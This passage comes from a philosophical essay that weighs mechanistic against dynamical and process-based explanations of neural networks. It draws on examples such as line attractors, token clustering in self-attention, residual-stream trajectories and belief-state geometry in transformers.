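William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen made a more conciliatory reply in 2010, using circadian rhythms as their example. In a cell's daily clock, a gene produces a protein that eventually switches the gene off, and production resumes once the protein has broken down. Whether the cycle continues or dies out depends on the rates of these operations, so we can't work it out from a list of parts and operations alone. We can work it out with equations, so Bechtel and Abrahamsen use dynamical models to describe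 how a mechanism's parts work together in time. *Nature of Dynamical Explanation* (Zednik 2011) also rejects the view that dynamical explanations as a class are an alternative to mechanistic ones.

Two neurons are enough to show how this applies to the line attractor. At each step, let each neuron pass half of its value to itself and half to the other:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

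If the state starts at $(1, 0)$, it becomes $(0.5, 0.5)$ and stays there. If we delete the second neuron, the first goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and continues to decay toward 0. The pair has a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, although neither neuron could hold a value by itself. The memory is therefore a result of organization, in the mechanists' sense. We can describe the memory without mentioning the neurons, but we need them to explain where the eigenvalue came from and what would change it.

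This organization includes something like rate and duration, which the equations for a single forward pass lack. The sentiment network loses information at a definite rate per token, and if its slowest mode faded after 10 tokens, its classifications would change. The feedback also supports Bechtel and Abrahamsen's earlier objection to defining mechanisms as running from start to finish, since each state results from one update and is the starting condition for the next.

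Some philosophers don't accept that this settles the matter. Meyer (2024) argues that dynamical causes are not always reducible to mechanistic explanations. He applies the interventionist test of causation to dynamical variables. On this test, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Position along the line is then a good candidate for a cause of the verdict, because in the one-dimensional example, moving the final state from 0.68 to −0.68 would reverse the verdict. A mechanist can agree, because a property of a mechanism's state can be a cause, as the voltage across a neuron's membrane is.

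### Things as stabilized processes

A more radical response is to deny that mechanisms are ultimately made of things. John Dupré and Daniel Nicholson defend this view for biology in their 2018 manifesto for a "processual" philosophy. They hold that the living world consists of processes, and that what we call things are processes stable enough, on some timescale, for us to treat as things. They compare an organism to a whirlpool, which keeps its shape only while water flows through it. An organism must likewise keep exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings to stay alive. It also changes form over its life, so no single stage, such as the caterpillar or the butterfly, is the whole organism.

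On this view, we should ask what keeps a persisting thing stable. This question works well for recurrent networks. In a basic recurrent network, the update replaces the whole hidden state at every token, so the memory that a review has been positive so far lasts only because the network keeps recreating it, much as a whirlpool lasts only while water keeps flowing through it. If something pushes the state off the line, the dynamics bring it back.

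Even the weights look less like things on a longer timescale. They are constant while the network reads a review, but training changes them thousands of times. In ordinary computer memory, the electric charges that store the weights leak away, so the hardware has to restore them many times a second. A process ontologist can therefore say that Kaiser's continuants are just the slower processes.

Machamer, Darden and Craver replied to process ontologists that they knew of no activity in neurobiology or molecular biology without an entity that performs it. Is there such an entity when a recurrent network's state vector drifts towards a line?

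A processor computes each new state from the old one using the network's weights, so the processor is the entity that performs the activity. The state is also a state of something, namely the network's units, because each unit has its own incoming weights and keeps its place in the vector from one token to the next. The units therefore provide a firmer basis for the state than the residual stream does, since the residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary.

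But the reply succeeds too easily if the whole network is the only entity we name. We could attribute any change in any system to the system itself, and a single entity with a single activity has no organization. The two-neuron example avoids this problem because it shows what each neuron contributes. Nobody has yet shown what each unit in the LSTM contributes to maintaining the line, so the mechanist's claim about the LSTM partly depends on future work.

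The reply also doesn't refute Dupré and Nicholson, who can grant that every activity has an entity and add that the entity is a stabilized process. Experiments on a network cannot decide between these views, because both predict the same states. In practice, the mechanist view encourages researchers to look for the parts that produce a change, while the process view also encourages them to ask why something stays the same.

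### Layers as time

A transformer computes $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$, which resembles one step in the motion of an object, so researchers have treated depth as time. The analogy is imperfect because each layer normally has its own weights, so the rule of motion changes at every step unless the model loops one block. Stability also differs, because a basic recurrent network has to learn an eigenvalue near 1 to hold a value, whereas the residual stream keeps its value whenever the layers add nothing.

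Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, treat token vectors as particles that attract one another through attention. In a simplified version, two tokens start at 0 and 1 on a line, attend equally to both positions, and move a tenth of the way towards their average in every layer. The gap between them shrinks to 0.9 after one layer and to 0.03 after 32. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if every layer has the same weights, tokens tend to cluster as depth goes to infinity. The kind of cluster depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix, and its location depends on the initial tokens.

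Clustering is a prediction about attention in general, and cataloguing individual heads would not have revealed it. Its relevance to real models is less certain, because complete clustering would erase the differences between tokens. *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) finds that when tokens can attend only to earlier ones, as in GPT-style models, they can remain in several clusters for a very long time. In *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025), Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi describe three phases for models without this restriction: the tokens collapse onto a few dimensions, then they form clusters, and then the clusters slowly merge. A model with a few dozen layers might stop well before the last phase. The theorems also assume fixed weights, and *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of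 Transformers* (2026) argues that training can lead tokens away from the clustered state after they first approach it.

### Trajectories in trained language models

Fernando and Guitchounts (*Transformer Dynamics*, 2025) followed the residual stream through Llama 3.1 8B. They plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change and found that the resulting path circled about 11 times on average through the network. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average was about zero. It is hard to say what the circling explains, because the stream's coordinates are not natural parts.

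They also "teleported" the stream to other points in a two-dimensional summary of its states and observed its path through later layers. After a jump in layer 7, 15 or 23, the stream tended to return towards its usual path. After a jump in layer 0 or 31, it often did not. The paper's abstract, however, places the attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers. Such recovery would be a property of the whole trajectory, like a state's return to the line in the sentiment network, and a circuit diagram would not show it. But each jump discarded everything outside the two dimensions, and the researchers acknowledge that subtler changes may have different effects.

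In a later, more precise study, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), Fernando and Guitchounts calculated exact Jacobians for every layer of three language models. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, each of which rotates the stream in a plane while stretching or shrinking it. The researchers then multiplied the Jacobians together to find which small changes at the first layer still affect the last. The effective rank, which estimates how many directions share most of the effect, was 6.7 for Llama, out of 4,096 dimensions. For OLMo 3 7B it was about 42 after training and 326 before, so the model learned most of this narrowing.

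Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the narrowing limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. Their measure is too weak to support this conclusion. If one direction is amplified ten times and a hundred others pass through at their original size, the effective rank is 20, although all 101 get through. The important directions can also differ from prompt to prompt. Still, an analysis of individual heads would be unlikely to find the narrowing, because it appears only when all the layers act in sequence.

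Other work from 2026 connects such dynamics with representations. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) relates Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens, an average of Jacobians, to Lyapunov theory, which studies how small disturbances grow or shrink over time. Lyapunov theory usually considers long-run behavior, but a transformer has a limited number of layers, so the paper uses only finite-time versions of the theory's quantities. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that the residual stream's motion from layer to layer "under-determines the computation", and its method for detecting reasoning errors also uses the stream's location at selected depths.

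### Belief states: from dynamics back to parts

The most specific predictions come from a theory of what any good predictor must track. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called its belief, and updates them with every token.

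One such source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. At first, an ideal predictor gives each of the three places in the pattern a probability of 1/3. After "10", the next token must be either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. Both times, the predictor gives the next token a 50% chance of being 0. But its beliefs about the place in the pattern differ, and only after "10" will one more token reveal that place for certain.

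For Mess3, a source with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues predicted this shape before looking for it in a trained transformer. Using linear regression, they then found a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations closely matched the fractal. The match disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. For another source, where many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction, distances between the network's representations tracked distances between beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31).

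An account of the network's parts would not have predicted the fractal, or that the network would preserve distinctions irrelevant to predicting the next token. But the regression shows only that researchers can read the beliefs from the residual stream, not that later layers use them. The theory also doesn't specify how the network computes the beliefs. An ideal predictor updates its belief one token at a time, while an attention head combines all the earlier tokens at once.

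Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer could do instead. If a head can only add a separate correction for each earlier token, their theory predicts that the fractal after attention will differ from the one after the MLP. It also predicts how strongly the head should attend to each position. For one version of Mess3, attention should be multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, regardless of the tokens. The trained network closely matched these predictions.

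The factor of 0.55 is an eigenvalue of the source that generated the data. A recurrent network could produce the same decay with a mode whose eigenvalue is 0.55, which shrinks by that factor at every token. The transformer produces it with an attention pattern that gives older tokens less weight. The decay rate would be the same in both networks, but disrupting the decay would take different interventions, such as ablating an attention head in the transformer or changing the recurrent weights in the recurrent network.
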